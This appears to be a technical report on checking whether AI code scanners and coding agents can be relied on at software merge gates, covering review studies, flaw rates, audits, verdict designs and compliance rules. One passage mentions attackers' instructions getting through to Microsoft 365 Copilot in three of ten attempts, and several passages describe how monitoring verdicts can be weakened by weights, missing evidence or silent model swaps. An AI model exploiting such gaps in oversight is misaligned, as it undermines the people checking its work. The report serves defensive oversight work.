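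| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Opus reviewed its own programs, it fixed three and broke three others, for no net gain. GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably but made Opus's worse. Requiring the author and reviewer to come from different companies would therefore have led to the worst pairing for Opus.

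Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from its being a different model.

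Even current models can fail badly at judging whether code is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to judge code that the same ten models had written. Half of the code was wrong in ways that the model that wrote it hadn't noticed. Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The errors were functional and harder than average to catch, because the model that wrote the code had already missed them, but errors missed by the author are also the ones that reach a reviewer in practice.

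A team can check whether a scanner shares the agent's blind spots by testing it alongside a scanner built on another model, using flaws from both human-written code and the agent's code. Suppose the scanner that shares the agent's model finds 80% of the flaws in human-written code and 50% of those in the agent's code, while the other scanner finds 80% and 70%. The other scanner's 10-point drop suggests that the agent's flaws are somewhat harder to find. The remaining 20 points of the first scanner's 30-point drop are probably due to sharing a model. Each of the four percentages must be based on enough flaws, or the difference could easily be due to chance.

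### Coding agents as authors

To compare agents with people, a team has to know who wrote each change, which may not be clear from the repository's history. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) reports that Codex's commits appear under the developer's own login and that fewer than 2% carry any marker of the agent's involvement. If the team counts unlabeled agent work as human, the two groups will look more alike than they are. Giving each agent its own account solves most of this problem and helps to limit the agent's permissions. The team should also record the agent's version and model, and keep a separate category for changes that an agent and a person wrote together.

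In September, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues published the most careful study of what happens after a merge. For each merged pull request, they looked for a later one that was labelled a fix, merged within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. They then used a language model to judge whether the later change fixed the earlier one. One of the researchers checked 60 fixes that the model had accepted and found that 54 were real fixes.

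Of 4,505 merged changes by agents, 22.9% had a possible later fix, but only 4.5% had one that this second step verified. A team that counts every later bug fix in the same file could overstate the number of agent changes that needed fixing fivefold.

Over the same period, 3.68% of agent-written changes and 2.34% of human-written ones needed a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. Half of the fixes came within a week, and agents wrote 69.6% of the fixes to their own changes. The study did not match changes by size or kind, so part of the gap may come from the work people give to agents. It also counted bugs of all kinds and missed fixes made in other files or after 30 days. The changes date from the first half of 2025, several model generations ago.

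Other measures give different rankings. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used much of the same data and found that projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's changes within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of human-written changes and 14.5% of Devin's. Its method counts any commit that looks like a revert and touches the change's most edited file, so some of those commits probably undid something else. Text patterns for insecure code appeared in 2.9% of agent-written changes and 4.6% of human-written ones, but in 9.5% of Claude Code's. Claude Code's typical change was also larger, at 495 lines compared with 52 for people.

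Change size alone can create a gap between the flaw rates of agents and people. Suppose 1% of small changes and 4% of large ones contain a flaw, no matter who writes them. If 70% of agents' changes and 30% of people's are large, the flaw rate will be 3.1% for agents and 1.9% for people. The kind of work matters too. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), agents do more documentation and testing, while people do more work on build systems and routine upkeep.

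The usual remedy is to match agent-written changes with similar human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), for example, compares 2,275 merged agent-written changes with the same number of human ones. A team could pair each agent-written change with a human one from the same repository and quarter, of similar size, with the same purpose and touching equally sensitive code. But if an agent writes 500 lines for a job that a person would do in 50, matching by size hides a real drawback of using the agent, so it also helps to compare flaws per completed task.

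The way a team looks for flaws can also decide the result. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared C++ programs written by people with programs written by three older open models. Static analysis showed no extra risk in the models' code. Checks on the running programs showed that the models' code had about twice the odds of a memory or arithmetic violation, while results from a formal verification tool suggested it had lower risk. Reviewers' attitudes can bias the comparison too. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that the merge rate for agents' security changes is 15.8 percentage points lower than for their other changes, compared with a gap of 4.3 points for people. This suggests that reviewers examine agents' security work more strictly. Because closer reading finds more flaws, the fairest comparison uses reviewers who don't know who wrote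 the code.

Suppliers can update agents, like scanners, without announcing it. The team can detect a decline in quality by charting follow-up fixes by agent version, but this takes time. If 3.7% of changes normally need a fix within 30 days, the team needs about 200 merged changes for an 80% chance of detecting that the rate has doubled, and about 2,800 for the same chance of detecting that it has risen by a quarter. Vulnerabilities are much rarer than bugs, so detecting a change in their rate takes even longer.

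Signs that appear sooner include the size of changes, failed tests on the first attempt, and the number of commits per pull request. In the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, a change with ten times as many commits as another in the same repository had about six times the odds of needing a fix. The rule-based scanner's findings are also useful because its rules stay fixed. If the agent and the AI scanner share a model, one update can change both, so fewer alarms from the AI scanner could mean either safer code or a weaker scanner.

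Noticing failures early matters more with agents because they build on their own mistakes. When Cuadron and Gupta gave agents 20 tasks in a row on the same code, a task that followed an unnoticed failure was about twice as likely to fail.

### Investigating an escaped vulnerability

An escaped vulnerability is the most direct evidence of a miss, but the number found depends on how hard people look. A new bug bounty program can double the count even if the scanner hasn't changed. Recent changes have also had less time for anyone to find their flaws, so a team should group escaped vulnerabilities by merge date and compare those found within a fixed period after the merge, such as 90 days.

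When someone reports an escape, the team can investigate it like this:

1. Find the change that introduced the flaw. The standard method looks up who last edited the lines that the fix altered, but it often leads to a harmless reorganization of the code. Yang and colleagues had a model check 1,168 such links and kept 736. The method also fails when the fix only adds lines, as with a missing permission check, so someone has to confirm the result.
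2. Retrieve the scan record and raw output for that change.
3. Restore the repository to its state on that day, without the later history.
4. Run the old configuration ten times, if it still exists, and the current one ten times.
5. Classify the cause.
6. Add the case to the test set, and search the product for similar flaws.

| What the team finds | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No complete scan, or an override | The change merged without a usable result | Tighten the gate's rules |
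| The scanner never received or opened the relevant code | Missing context | Supply more code or change the routing |
| The flaw is in the raw output but not in the report | A filter dropped it | Change the filter and retest |
| The report included the flaw | Someone dismissed it, or the gate treated it as minor | Review dismissals and severity rules |
| The old configuration finds it in some reruns | Unstable miss | Scan each change more than once |
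| The old configuration reads the code but misses it in every rerun | Stable miss | Add a rule, change the prompt or assign a person |
| The change was safe when it merged | A later change or a newly discovered package flaw | Scan the whole product regularly |

An AI reviewer's raw output is worth reading closely because it shows whether the reviewer raised a concern before passing faulty code. In tests of Claude 5.5 models on code that was plausible but wrong, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) counted 163 reviews that named a specific functional concern and passed the code anyway, and 106 that raised no concern. A stricter blocking rule might change the verdict in some of the 163 reviews, but it would not change any of the 106.

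The team should test both the old configuration and the current one on flaws that escaped, because a scanner can miss a flaw on one run and find it on the next. Suppose the old scanner missed 20 flaws, each of which it had a 50% chance of finding. A new scanner of the same ability will find about ten of them, which looks like an improvement on zero. Rerunning the old scanner will also find about ten, which shows that nothing has improved. If the old configuration finds a flaw reliably and the current one doesn't, the scanner has got worse at that kind of flaw, and the team should run the whole test set.

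After a caching bug in Claude Code got past Anthropic's reviews in spring 2026, the company reran its AI reviewer on the pull requests responsible. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the repositories needed for complete context, but Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic then began to let its reviewer read additional repositories.

That was a sensible response, but the test leaves some doubt about why Opus 4.7 found the bug. Anthropic doesn't report whether the model would have found it without the extra repositories, or how many times each model was run. Testing both models several times with and without the repositories would separate the effect of the model from that of the context. The investigators also knew by then which repositories mattered. A reviewer at the gate has to choose them without that knowledge, so the team should test a general rule for choosing repositories.

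When the team adds an escape to its test set, it can use the fixed version as a matching clean case. The team should score escapes separately from the main recall figure, because they are biased against the current scanner and in favor of any replacement. It should also write a few variants of each escape, since a provider may train later models on the published vulnerability.

### Auditing clean results

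Escapes include only the misses that somebody happened to discover. To estimate the total number of misses, experts have to examine a random sample of the changes that the scanner passed, because changes chosen for looking suspicious can't represent the rest.

Suppose the scanner checks 10,000 changes in a quarter, finds 160 confirmed flaws and returns 9,350 clean results. Experts audit 600 of the clean results and find three flawed changes. The estimated number of misses is

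$$\frac{3}{600} \times 9{,}350 \approx 47,$$

and estimated recall is 160/(160 + 47), or 77%. The range is wide. A 95% interval for three out of 600 runs from about 0.17% to 1.5%, which means between 16 and 137 misses and a recall between 54% and 91%.

Finding no flaws is also informative if the sample is big enough. If the team finds none in 600 audits, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of clean results are wrong, so recall is at least 77%. If it finds none in 100 audits, it can claim only that recall is at least 37%. At half an hour each, 600 audits take 300 hours, so a smaller team may have to combine audits from several quarters, which is valid only if the scanner's configuration has stayed the same.

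Experts miss flaws too. If they catch only 70% of the flaws in the code they audit, the estimate of flaws the scanner missed rises from 47 to 67, and its recall falls to 70%. The team can measure the experts' catch rate by adding changes with known flaws to the sample. Including changes that the scanner flagged, and hiding its verdicts, keeps the experts from assuming that every change is clean.

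Sampling risky code more heavily makes better use of the auditors' time. Suppose 35 of 40 missed flaws are in the 1,350 clean changes that touch logins, payments or permissions. Auditing 300 of those and 300 of the others, instead of 600 at random, reduces the standard error of the estimate from about 25 missed flaws to 17. The team has to multiply the share of flawed changes in each sample by the size of its group, then add the two results. Pooling the 600 audits would make the scanner look much worse than it is.

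## Turning the evidence into a merge decision

Test results, scan records, change alarms and audits are all evidence of whether a team can rely on its scanner, but the merge gate needs one current answer before it lets a change through. In September 2026, Lupo and colleagues published a design for working out that answer. The result is an assurance verdict, which covers whether the team can rely on the scanner, not whether the change is safe.

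### How the design reaches a verdict

The design separates three things that change at different times:

- The policy sets out what the scanner has to achieve and what the gate does with each verdict.
- The evidence records what happened when the scanner ran, and in which configuration.
- The computation is a fixed program that applies the policy to the evidence.

If a manager tightens the policy, the program can recalculate the verdict from stored results without running another scan.

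The policy is a tree, which the paper calls a posture tree because "posture" is the security industry's word for how well protected something currently is. Its root is the claim that someone is accountable for, such as the example claim about SQL injection and missing permission checks. Branches divide the claim into objectives and risks, and each path ends in a test that supplies evidence. The evidence covers the scanner's findings, how its runs went, what data left the company, how stable the results were and whether the records are intact.

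The program counts an observation only if it matches a fingerprint that identifies the current configuration, is recent enough and has an intact record. It keeps rejected observations on file but leaves them out of the calculation.

Each admitted observation is a number from 0 to 1, such as 1 for a flaw found and 0 for a flaw missed. A test's score is the average of its observations. A branch's score is a weighted average of the scores below it,

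$$s = \sum_{c} w_c\, s_c, \qquad \sum_{c} w_c = 1,$$

where $s_c$ is the score of item $c$ and $w_c$ is its weight under the policy. The sum covers only items with admitted evidence. The policy also sets a minimum score for each item and marks some branches as mandatory.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Inconclusive | Required evidence is missing or doesn't match the current configuration |
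| Fail | A mandatory branch fails, or the overall score is below its minimum |
| Pass with exceptions | The overall score is high enough, but an optional branch fails |
| Pass | None of the above |

A new scanner is inconclusive until matching evidence arrives. The verdict is also inconclusive if the program can't finish within the gate's time limit.

If one mandatory branch has clearly failed and another has no evidence, a team should record a fail, because new evidence on the second branch couldn't make the claim hold. Calling the verdict inconclusive would make a known failure look like a temporary gap in the evidence.

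### One claim through four events

Suppose a team builds a tree for the example claim. Every branch is mandatory except the one for completed scans, and the overall score has to be at least 0.85.

| Branch | Weight | Minimum | January 4 | February 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injections found | 0.3 | 80% | 55 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Missing permission checks found | 0.3 | 80%, later 90% | 51 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
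| Clean changes not flagged | 0.2 | 96% | 291 of 300 | 290 of 300 |
| Scans completed | 0.1 | 95% | 823 of 840 | 832 of 840 |
| Scans sent only to approved providers | 0.1 | 100% | 840 of 840 | 840 of 840 |

On January 4 every branch reaches its minimum and the overall score is 0.92, so the verdict is a pass.

On January 20 the company decides that the accounts service needs more protection and raises the minimum for missing permission checks to 90%. The scanner found 85% of them, so the verdict becomes a fail, even though the score is still 0.92 and nobody has run a new scan. If that branch had been optional, the verdict would have been a pass with exceptions.

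This failure is a reason to distrust clean results, but it doesn't change how likely a high-severity finding is to be real. The gate should therefore keep blocking changes with such findings, and human reviewers should check permissions more carefully. A single verdict can't express both conclusions, so it makes sense to keep one tree for whether a finding justifies a block and another for whether a clean result justifies an approval.

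On February 8 the team switches to a newer model. The fingerprint changes, so the program rejects all the January evidence and the verdict becomes inconclusive, with no score. The new model may well be better, but nobody has tested it. The team could have avoided this by running the test set on the new model before the switch.

The team runs the test set overnight. On February 9 the scanner passes every branch, including the stricter one, with an overall score of 0.96.

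A hidden model swap leaves the fingerprint unchanged, so the old evidence still matches and the verdict remains a pass. One remedy is to include a counter in the fingerprint and raise it whenever the team confirms an alarm from its change monitors, so that the old evidence no longer matches.

### The experiment with RepoAudit

Lupo and colleagues tried their program on RepoAudit, an AI scanner that searches whole repositories. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepoAudit*, describe how it works:

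1. An initiator uses simple patterns to find places where a bug could start, such as a variable set to an empty value.
2. An explorer asks a language model to follow that value through the code, one function at a time, and stores the results for later steps.
3. A validator checks that the steps could happen in that order and that the conditions along the way don't contradict each other. It discards reports that fail.

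Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RepoAudit reported 51 bugs in 15 C and C++ projects, of which 40 were real, a precision of 78%. The real bugs were all 21 that earlier studies had reported and 19 new ones. Scanning a project took 26 minutes and cost $2.54 on average. Infer, a rule-based scanner from Meta, found seven real bugs and raised two false alarms, but it couldn't analyze seven of the projects. RepoAudit's false alarms more than tripled without its validator. RepoAudit follows a value through at most four functions, so it can miss bugs that span more.

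RepoAudit's precision depends on the model it uses; with three other models, it ranges from 82% to 88%. The program of ISSTA (2025), a software-testing conference, reports that RepoAudit found 38 real bugs in 15 real-world projects, with 65% precision. A team therefore can't tell which result applies from the scanner's name alone.

None of these figures describes the scanner in the experiment by Lupo and colleagues, who ran RepoAudit 80 times on one toy Python benchmark for null pointer errors, in which code uses a missing value as if it were there. Half the runs used GPT-4o-mini and half used GPT-4.1, both now old. The researchers then changed the policy or the model and measured how long the program took to publish a new verdict.

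Updating one verdict took at most 1.1 milliseconds. Updating 1,000 contexts, each standing for a separate gate with its own verdict, took at most 1.62 seconds with one worker process and 0.32 seconds with eight, within the five-second limit set in advance. The program also gave the expected verdict after each change. For example, changing the model made the verdict inconclusive.

The 1.1-millisecond figure is the slowest of only three updates in a single run, and the 1,000 contexts were copies of one set of evidence. The speed isn't surprising, because averaging a few dozen stored results takes little computation. More importantly, the experiment measured only speed. It didn't test whether the scanner was accurate or whether a pass meant a team could safely rely on it.

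Gathering new evidence takes far longer. The overnight test in the example needs 840 scans. At Cloudflare's median of 3 minutes 39 seconds, they would take 51 hours one after another, or about an hour with 50 running at once. After an unplanned model change, a gate therefore returns an inconclusive verdict in milliseconds, but a useful one may take an hour or more.

### What an average hides

The design scores a test by its average, so finding 4 of 5 flaws counts the same as finding 400 of 500. Both are 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 38% to 96% for the small test and from 76% to 83% for the large one. A safer rule uses the interval. The branch passes if the lower end is at or above the minimum, fails if the upper end is below it, and is inconclusive otherwise. With a minimum of 75%, the two rules compare like this:

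| Flaws found | 95% interval | Verdict from the average | Verdict from the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% | Pass | Inconclusive |
| 400 of 500 | 76% to 83% | Pass | Pass |
| 35 of 50 | 56% to 81% | Fail | Inconclusive |
| 30 of 50 | 46% to 72% | Fail | Fail |

The interval rule would also have changed the example's first verdict, on January 4, to inconclusive, because finding 51 of 60 missing permission checks puts the lower end of the interval at 74%.

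These intervals use the Wilson formula because the usual one, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works badly in small tests. If a scanner finds 20 of 20 flaws, the usual formula gives a range from 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations with 100 cases that the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals performed well. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against using bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, with fewer than 100 cases. A team that resamples its flaws to account for repeated scans should therefore leave some margin.

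The interval rule also needs a minimum number of cases. If a scanner finds 16 of 16 flaws, the lower end of its interval is 81%, but 16 cases can't cover many ways of getting a permission check wrong. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases, and a merge gate should probably require more than that.

If a language model decides which findings match the labels, its mistakes affect the score. Arawjo shows that a model grader can agree substantially with people and still produce a convincing but false result. To correct for this, people can recheck a random sample of the grader's decisions and adjust the score by the difference they find. For example, suppose the grader credits the scanner with 51 of 60 flaws, and a person who rechecks 20 cases finds one credit undeserved. The estimate then drops by five points, from 85% to 80%. The uncertainty interval also has to widen,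 because a correction based on only 20 cases is imprecise.

The interval rule's main drawback is that its results are often inconclusive. A scanner with a true recall of 85% would pass a 60-case test with an 80% minimum only about 10% of the time, and nearly all its other results would be inconclusive. A scanner with 95% recall would pass 92% of the time. A team can avoid many inconclusive results by applying the rule only when it adopts a configuration. A pass can then stand until the configuration changes, a control chart raises an alarm, or the evidence expires.

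A weighted average across branches can also meet the required score when one branch falls below its own minimum. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026), an earlier version of the design, applies it to a fictional company's use of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Attackers' instructions got through in three of ten attempts, and the branch for that risk scored 77%, below its minimum of 80%. Strong scores for data protection raised the total to 81.8%, so the verdict was "Green with Exceptions". If the calculation had used the lower end of the interval for those ten attempts (40%) instead of the average (70%), the total would have been 75.8%, below the required 80%.

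According to the paper, averages can dilute failures, though the exception stays visible in the report. That helps a manager who reads it, but an automatic gate may act only on the verdict. The September design solves this problem with mandatory branches, if someone marks the right ones as mandatory.

Missing evidence can even raise the score. Suppose the branch for missing permission checks were optional and its January evidence expired. The program would divide that branch's weight among the other branches, and the overall score would rise from 0.92 to 0.95. A team should therefore require evidence for every branch it cares about, including optional ones.

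*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 ways of calculating confidence in a safety argument and found that nine of them could give implausible results. One of the nine used weighted averages, which could hide missing or contrary evidence. Suppose an argument covers 21 equally weighted dangers, with perfect scores for 20 and no evidence at all for the other. The average is still about 95%.

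Newer methods try to avoid these results. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) uses simple rules of probability, including one that adds up the doubts about claims that must all be true. The example claim gives three figures with 95% confidence in each. Without knowing how the possible errors are related, the team can be only 85% confident that all three are right. It would need about 98.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in all three. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes the same point about large arguments, where small doubts can add up to a significant one.

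*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) instead keeps belief, disbelief and uncertainty as separate numbers that add up to 1. Under a common conversion, 4 of 5 gives 0.57, 0.14 and 0.29, while 400 of 500 gives about 0.80, 0.20 and 0.00. An average would lose this difference. But Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for some methods that worked in a similar way, so a team shouldn't assume that a more detailed calculation is sounder.

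The simplest solution for a merge gate is to stop basing decisions on the overall score. If every important branch has to pass on its own interval, a high score on one branch can't make up for a failure on another. The overall score can still go on a dashboard.

### Who sets the weights, minimums and expiry dates

In the earlier paper by Lupo and colleagues, the organization sets weights and minimums by hand, according to how much risk it accepts. Graydon and Holloway found no strict guidelines for choosing such numbers and suspected that nobody could write any. In one experiment they review, students judged the same argument twice, and their second answers differed from their first by roughly 0.6 to 1.0 steps on a five-point scale.

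A team can at least check whether changing the weights would change the verdict. The Copilot example would pass unless the failing branch had more than about 63% of the weight, and it had 40%. If a small change in the weights would reverse a verdict, people should review the branches and decide.

Someone under pressure to merge could try different policy settings until one passes, because recalculating a verdict takes about a millisecond and no new scans. The company's security staff should therefore set the minimums and mandatory branches before they see the results. Repository owners could then make the rules stricter but not looser, and the record should keep every policy tried and its verdict.

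A team can base expiry dates on how often hosted models change without notice. Chauvin and colleagues found about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within $t$ years is $1-e^{-0.86t}$. The chance is 12% over the eight weeks of the example claim, and a team that accepts a 5% chance would have to retest about every three weeks. These figures are rough because the rate varies among providers. A team with good change monitors can wait longer between tests. Either way, the team should start each retest several days before the old evidence expires.

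### What to do when the verdict is inconclusive

In this design, the policy determines whether a gate holds a change (fail closed) or admits it with a recorded exception (fail open). A gate can also send the change to a person or fall back on a rule-based scanner.

The best choice depends on the scanner's role. The table compares the average loss per change, assuming that 2% of changes contain a flaw and each flaw that escapes costs 20,000. The AI scanner normally finds 80% of flaws. A reviewer finds half of the flaws that reach review, and an extra review costs 120. The rule-based scanner finds half of all flaws and wasn't already blocking changes. The table excludes the cost of false alarms.

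| Choice | Scanner blocks on findings, and a person always reviews | Clean result is the only approval |
|---|---|---|
| Hold until the scanner passes again | 40, plus the cost of the delay | 80, plus the cost of the delay |
| Admit with a recorded exception | 200 | 400 |
| Send to a person | 220 (second review) | 320 |
| Use the rule-based scanner instead | 100 | 200 |

If the scanner only posts comments, the gate can ignore the verdict, and the scanner can keep commenting with a note that nobody has tested the current configuration.

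If the scanner blocks changes, the gate can usually admit them with a recorded exception, because a person still reviews each one. A second review costs slightly more than it saves on ordinary changes, but on riskier changes, of which perhaps 5% contain a flaw, it reduces the average loss from 500 to 370. For code that handles logins or payments, holding the change briefly may be better still. The gate should also keep the untested scanner's findings, because they are worth reading.

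If a clean result is the only approval, the gate shouldn't admit changes by default, since nothing else would check them. The rule-based scanner looks like the best substitute in the table only because it finds half of the flaws. It may find none of the missing permission checks, for which the loss would be 400, so changes that affect permissions should go to a person. A team that has replaced human review with the scanner should do the same, but it may no longer have enough reviewers. Cloudflare handles about 67 merge requests an hour, and at half an hour each, reviewing them all would keep about 33 people busy.

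The right response also depends on the cause of the verdict. A hold makes sense if the provider will probably recover within the hour, or if a retest is nearly finished. If the team has too few test cases, a hold could last for weeks, so the policy should set a time limit, perhaps an hour, after which the change goes to a person. Waiting won't help after a fail, so the team has to change the scanner or give it a smaller role.

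When a gate admits changes with exceptions, it should list those changes so they can be scanned as soon as the verdict is a pass again. A company that releases new code once a day can let developers merge during the gap and hold only the release until these scans finish.

Frequent inconclusive verdicts could lead a team to switch the check off. Lupo and colleagues didn't measure how repeated holds affect developers, but the risk seems real because an inconclusive verdict blocks developers over a problem that is unrelated to their code and that they can't fix. At Cloudflare, a two-hour gap would affect about 134 merge requests. If the gate held them all and developers used the emergency override on half, that would add 67 overrides to a monthly total of 288.

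A team can track for how many working hours the verdict is inconclusive, and why. If inconclusive verdicts are common even though the team tests new and fallback models in advance, it should admit more changes with exceptions or collect more test cases. Lowering the minimums would also reduce inconclusive verdicts, but the team could then claim less for the scanner.

### Exceptions and emergency overrides

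Every exception should have an owner and an end date. Otherwise a pass with exceptions can become permanent, and people will stop noticing what the scanner fails to do. If nobody has fixed the problem by the end date, the verdict should change to a fail unless someone senior to the owner agrees to an extension.

Emergency overrides need their own rules, because an urgent fix may have to go out while the gate is holding changes. The engineer on duty can reasonably approve an override when the verdict is inconclusive, since nobody knows of a flaw in the change. If the scanner has reported a serious finding, the company is accepting a known risk, so someone with authority over the affected service should decide. A coding agent shouldn't be able to approve either kind of override.

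The override should let the change skip the wait while the scan continues in the background. Its record should include:

- who requested it and who approved it
- the reason it couldn't wait
- the commit, the verdict and any open findings at the time
- who will review it, and by when

Someone other than the requester should do that review, ideally by the next working day. The reviewer checks the merged code's scan, run with a configuration that passes, and decides whether to keep, fix or reverse the change. The reviewer also asks whether the emergency was real and whether the normal route would have been fast enough. If the change contained a flaw, the team should investigate it like any other escaped vulnerability.

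At Cloudflare's rate of 288 overrides a month, reviewing each one for half an hour would take 144 hours. A large company could scan them all and have people read only those with findings, those in sensitive code, and a random sample of the rest. If reviews for a repository fall behind, the company should allow it no more non-urgent exceptions until they are caught up.

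## Showing auditors that the scanner can still be relied on

The merge gate only requires a verdict for today, but an auditor wants to know whether the team had good reason to rely on the scanner over the whole past year. The auditor, who may work for a customer, a regulator or the company itself, has to be able to check the answer without taking the team's word for it. A team that records its scans, tests and exceptions as it goes already has most of the evidence, but still has to match it to the auditor's requirements, many of which predate AI scanners.

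### What NIST's software framework asks for

The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is NIST's list of recommended practices for producing secure software. Each practice has tasks, and each task has optional examples. Version 1.1 is the latest version NIST is known to have finalized. The framework is voluntary for organizations outside government (NIST, 2022), though a customer can require it by contract.

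*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft successor to version 1.1, published in December 2025. Comments closed on January 30, and NIST slides scheduled the final version for March 31. NIST seems to have missed that date. In April, its *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* still listed version 1.1 as final. In November, the contents of its *Secure Software Development, Security, and Operations (DevSecOps) Practices* still left out both practices that version 1.2 adds. A team should therefore cite version 1.1 in contracts and audits, and use the draft as a preview.

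These are the tasks that matter most for a scanner. Only PO.6.2 is new in the draft.

| Task | What it asks for | What a team with an AI scanner can show |
|---|---|---|
| PO.3.1 | Specify the tools needed to reduce identified risks | The scanner's claim, role and flaw types |
| PO.3.2 | Deploy, operate and maintain tools securely | Pinned harness version, change monitors, limited permissions |
| PO.3.3 | Configure tools to produce records of their work | A signed record of every scan |
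| PO.4.1 | Define criteria for security checks and track them | Minimum scores, verdicts and exceptions |
| PO.4.2 | Gather the information the criteria need, and protect it | Test results that neither the scanner nor coding agents can alter |
| PO.6.2 | Look for new tools and techniques that help avoid errors | Trials of other scanners on flaws that escaped |
| PS.1.1 | Limit access to code and configuration | Separate accounts, and a protected branch for prompts and gate rules |
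| PW.7.1 | Decide whether to use code review, code analysis or both | A written rule on which changes a person must read |
| PW.7.2 | Carry out the review or analysis, and record and triage every issue | Findings, fixes, and reasons for dismissals |
| RV.1.2 | Look for vulnerabilities that earlier checks missed | Regular scans of released code, and audits of clean results |
| RV.3.1 to RV.3.4 | Find root causes, look for similar flaws and improve the process | An investigation and a new test case for each escape |

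SSDF task PW.7.1 defines code review as a person looking directly at the code, and code analysis as the use of tools. An AI scanner therefore performs code analysis, even if its supplier sells it as a code reviewer. If a company's policy requires code review as the SSDF defines it, an approval from Copilot doesn't meet that requirement.

PW.7.2 covers all discovered issues, so a harness that drops findings before anyone sees them may not comply. The team can reasonably argue that an unconfirmed finding isn't yet an issue, but it should keep the raw output so an auditor can see what the harness dropped.

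The largest gap is that no task covers measuring recall, the share of flaws a tool finds. The examples under PO.3.2 suggest assessing each tool's security, verifying its integrity and monitoring its logs, but a scanner that reported every change as clean could do well on all three. Recall fits best under PO.4.1, where one example says the criteria should show how effectively the organization manages security risk.

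For compilers, Booth and colleagues suggest stricter practices under PW.6: managing updates through a formal process, auditing unexpected changes and continuously verifying that builds use the approved configuration. The same practices make sense for an AI scanner, because its behavior changes more often than a compiler's.

The draft's other new practice, PS.4, recommends that software suppliers release updates in stages, provide a way to return to the previous version and, preferably, let customers control updates. A buyer can therefore cite PS.4 when asking a scanner's supplier for pinned versions and advance notice. The draft also recommends that customers of hosted services agree with the provider on who is responsible for each task and how the provider will attest to its part.

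The draft doesn't mention AI. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) adds AI tasks to version 1.1, but they concern developing models, which is the supplier's work. NIST's *DevSecOps Practices*, a draft guide that was open for comment until November 9, is more relevant. In its introduction, NIST advises people to validate AI-generated content and teams to be able to trace models and modifications, so that AI-assisted work gets a level of review comparable to human changes. CIS and SAFECode (2026), two industry bodies that publish an SSDF-based guide for assessors, also want AI-generated code to go through the same testing and review as human code. That rule is sensible for coding agents, but it gives assessors no standard for how well an AI scanner has to perform.

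### How often to check each control

NIST's Special Publication 800-137, from 2011, covers continuous monitoring of security controls in US federal systems, and other organizations can follow it voluntarily. "Continuous" here means often enough to support decisions about risk, so some controls may need checking every minute and others once a year. The publication sets no fixed intervals, so each organization chooses its own based on factors such as how often a control changes, how critical its function is, whether it has known weaknesses, what the current threats are and how much risk the organization accepts.

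For an AI scanner, that reasoning could lead to this schedule:

| What to check | How often | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, stop reason and completion status | Every scan | They can change within minutes, and checking costs almost nothing |
| Probes of the provider's API | Hourly | Hosted models change without notice, and probes are cheap |
| Recall on the hidden test set | Weekly, and before any planned configuration change | The claim depends on it, but each run costs money |
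| Dismissals and exceptions | Monthly | Developers under deadline pressure may misuse them |
| Gate rules and permissions | On every change, with a full review each quarter | They rarely change, but one edit can disable the gate |
| Sample of clean results | Quarterly | It takes a lot of expert time |
| The claim and its minimum scores | Yearly, and after a serious escape | The company's tolerance for risk changes slowly |

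The intervals between checks should change with the evidence. After a confirmed drop in recall, for example, the team might run the hidden test daily for a month. An auditor should ask why the team chose each interval. If the team checks everything once a year, shortly before the audit, it is basing the schedule on the audit rather than on risk.

### Legal duties and industry rules

| Document | Who has to follow it |
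|---|---|
| SSDF and SP 800-137 | Voluntary for private companies, unless a contract requires them |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU, by law |
| PCI DSS | Businesses that handle payment card data, through contracts with banks and card companies |

Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires manufacturers to apply "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security, fix vulnerabilities without delay and list the software components the product contains. The Act doesn't require any particular kind of code review. An AI scanner can contribute to the tests and reviews, but it is hard to show that they are effective without evidence of what the scanner finds.

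The act also requires products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market. If a developer dismisses a real finding to meet a release date, the company will struggle to argue that it didn't know about the flaw.

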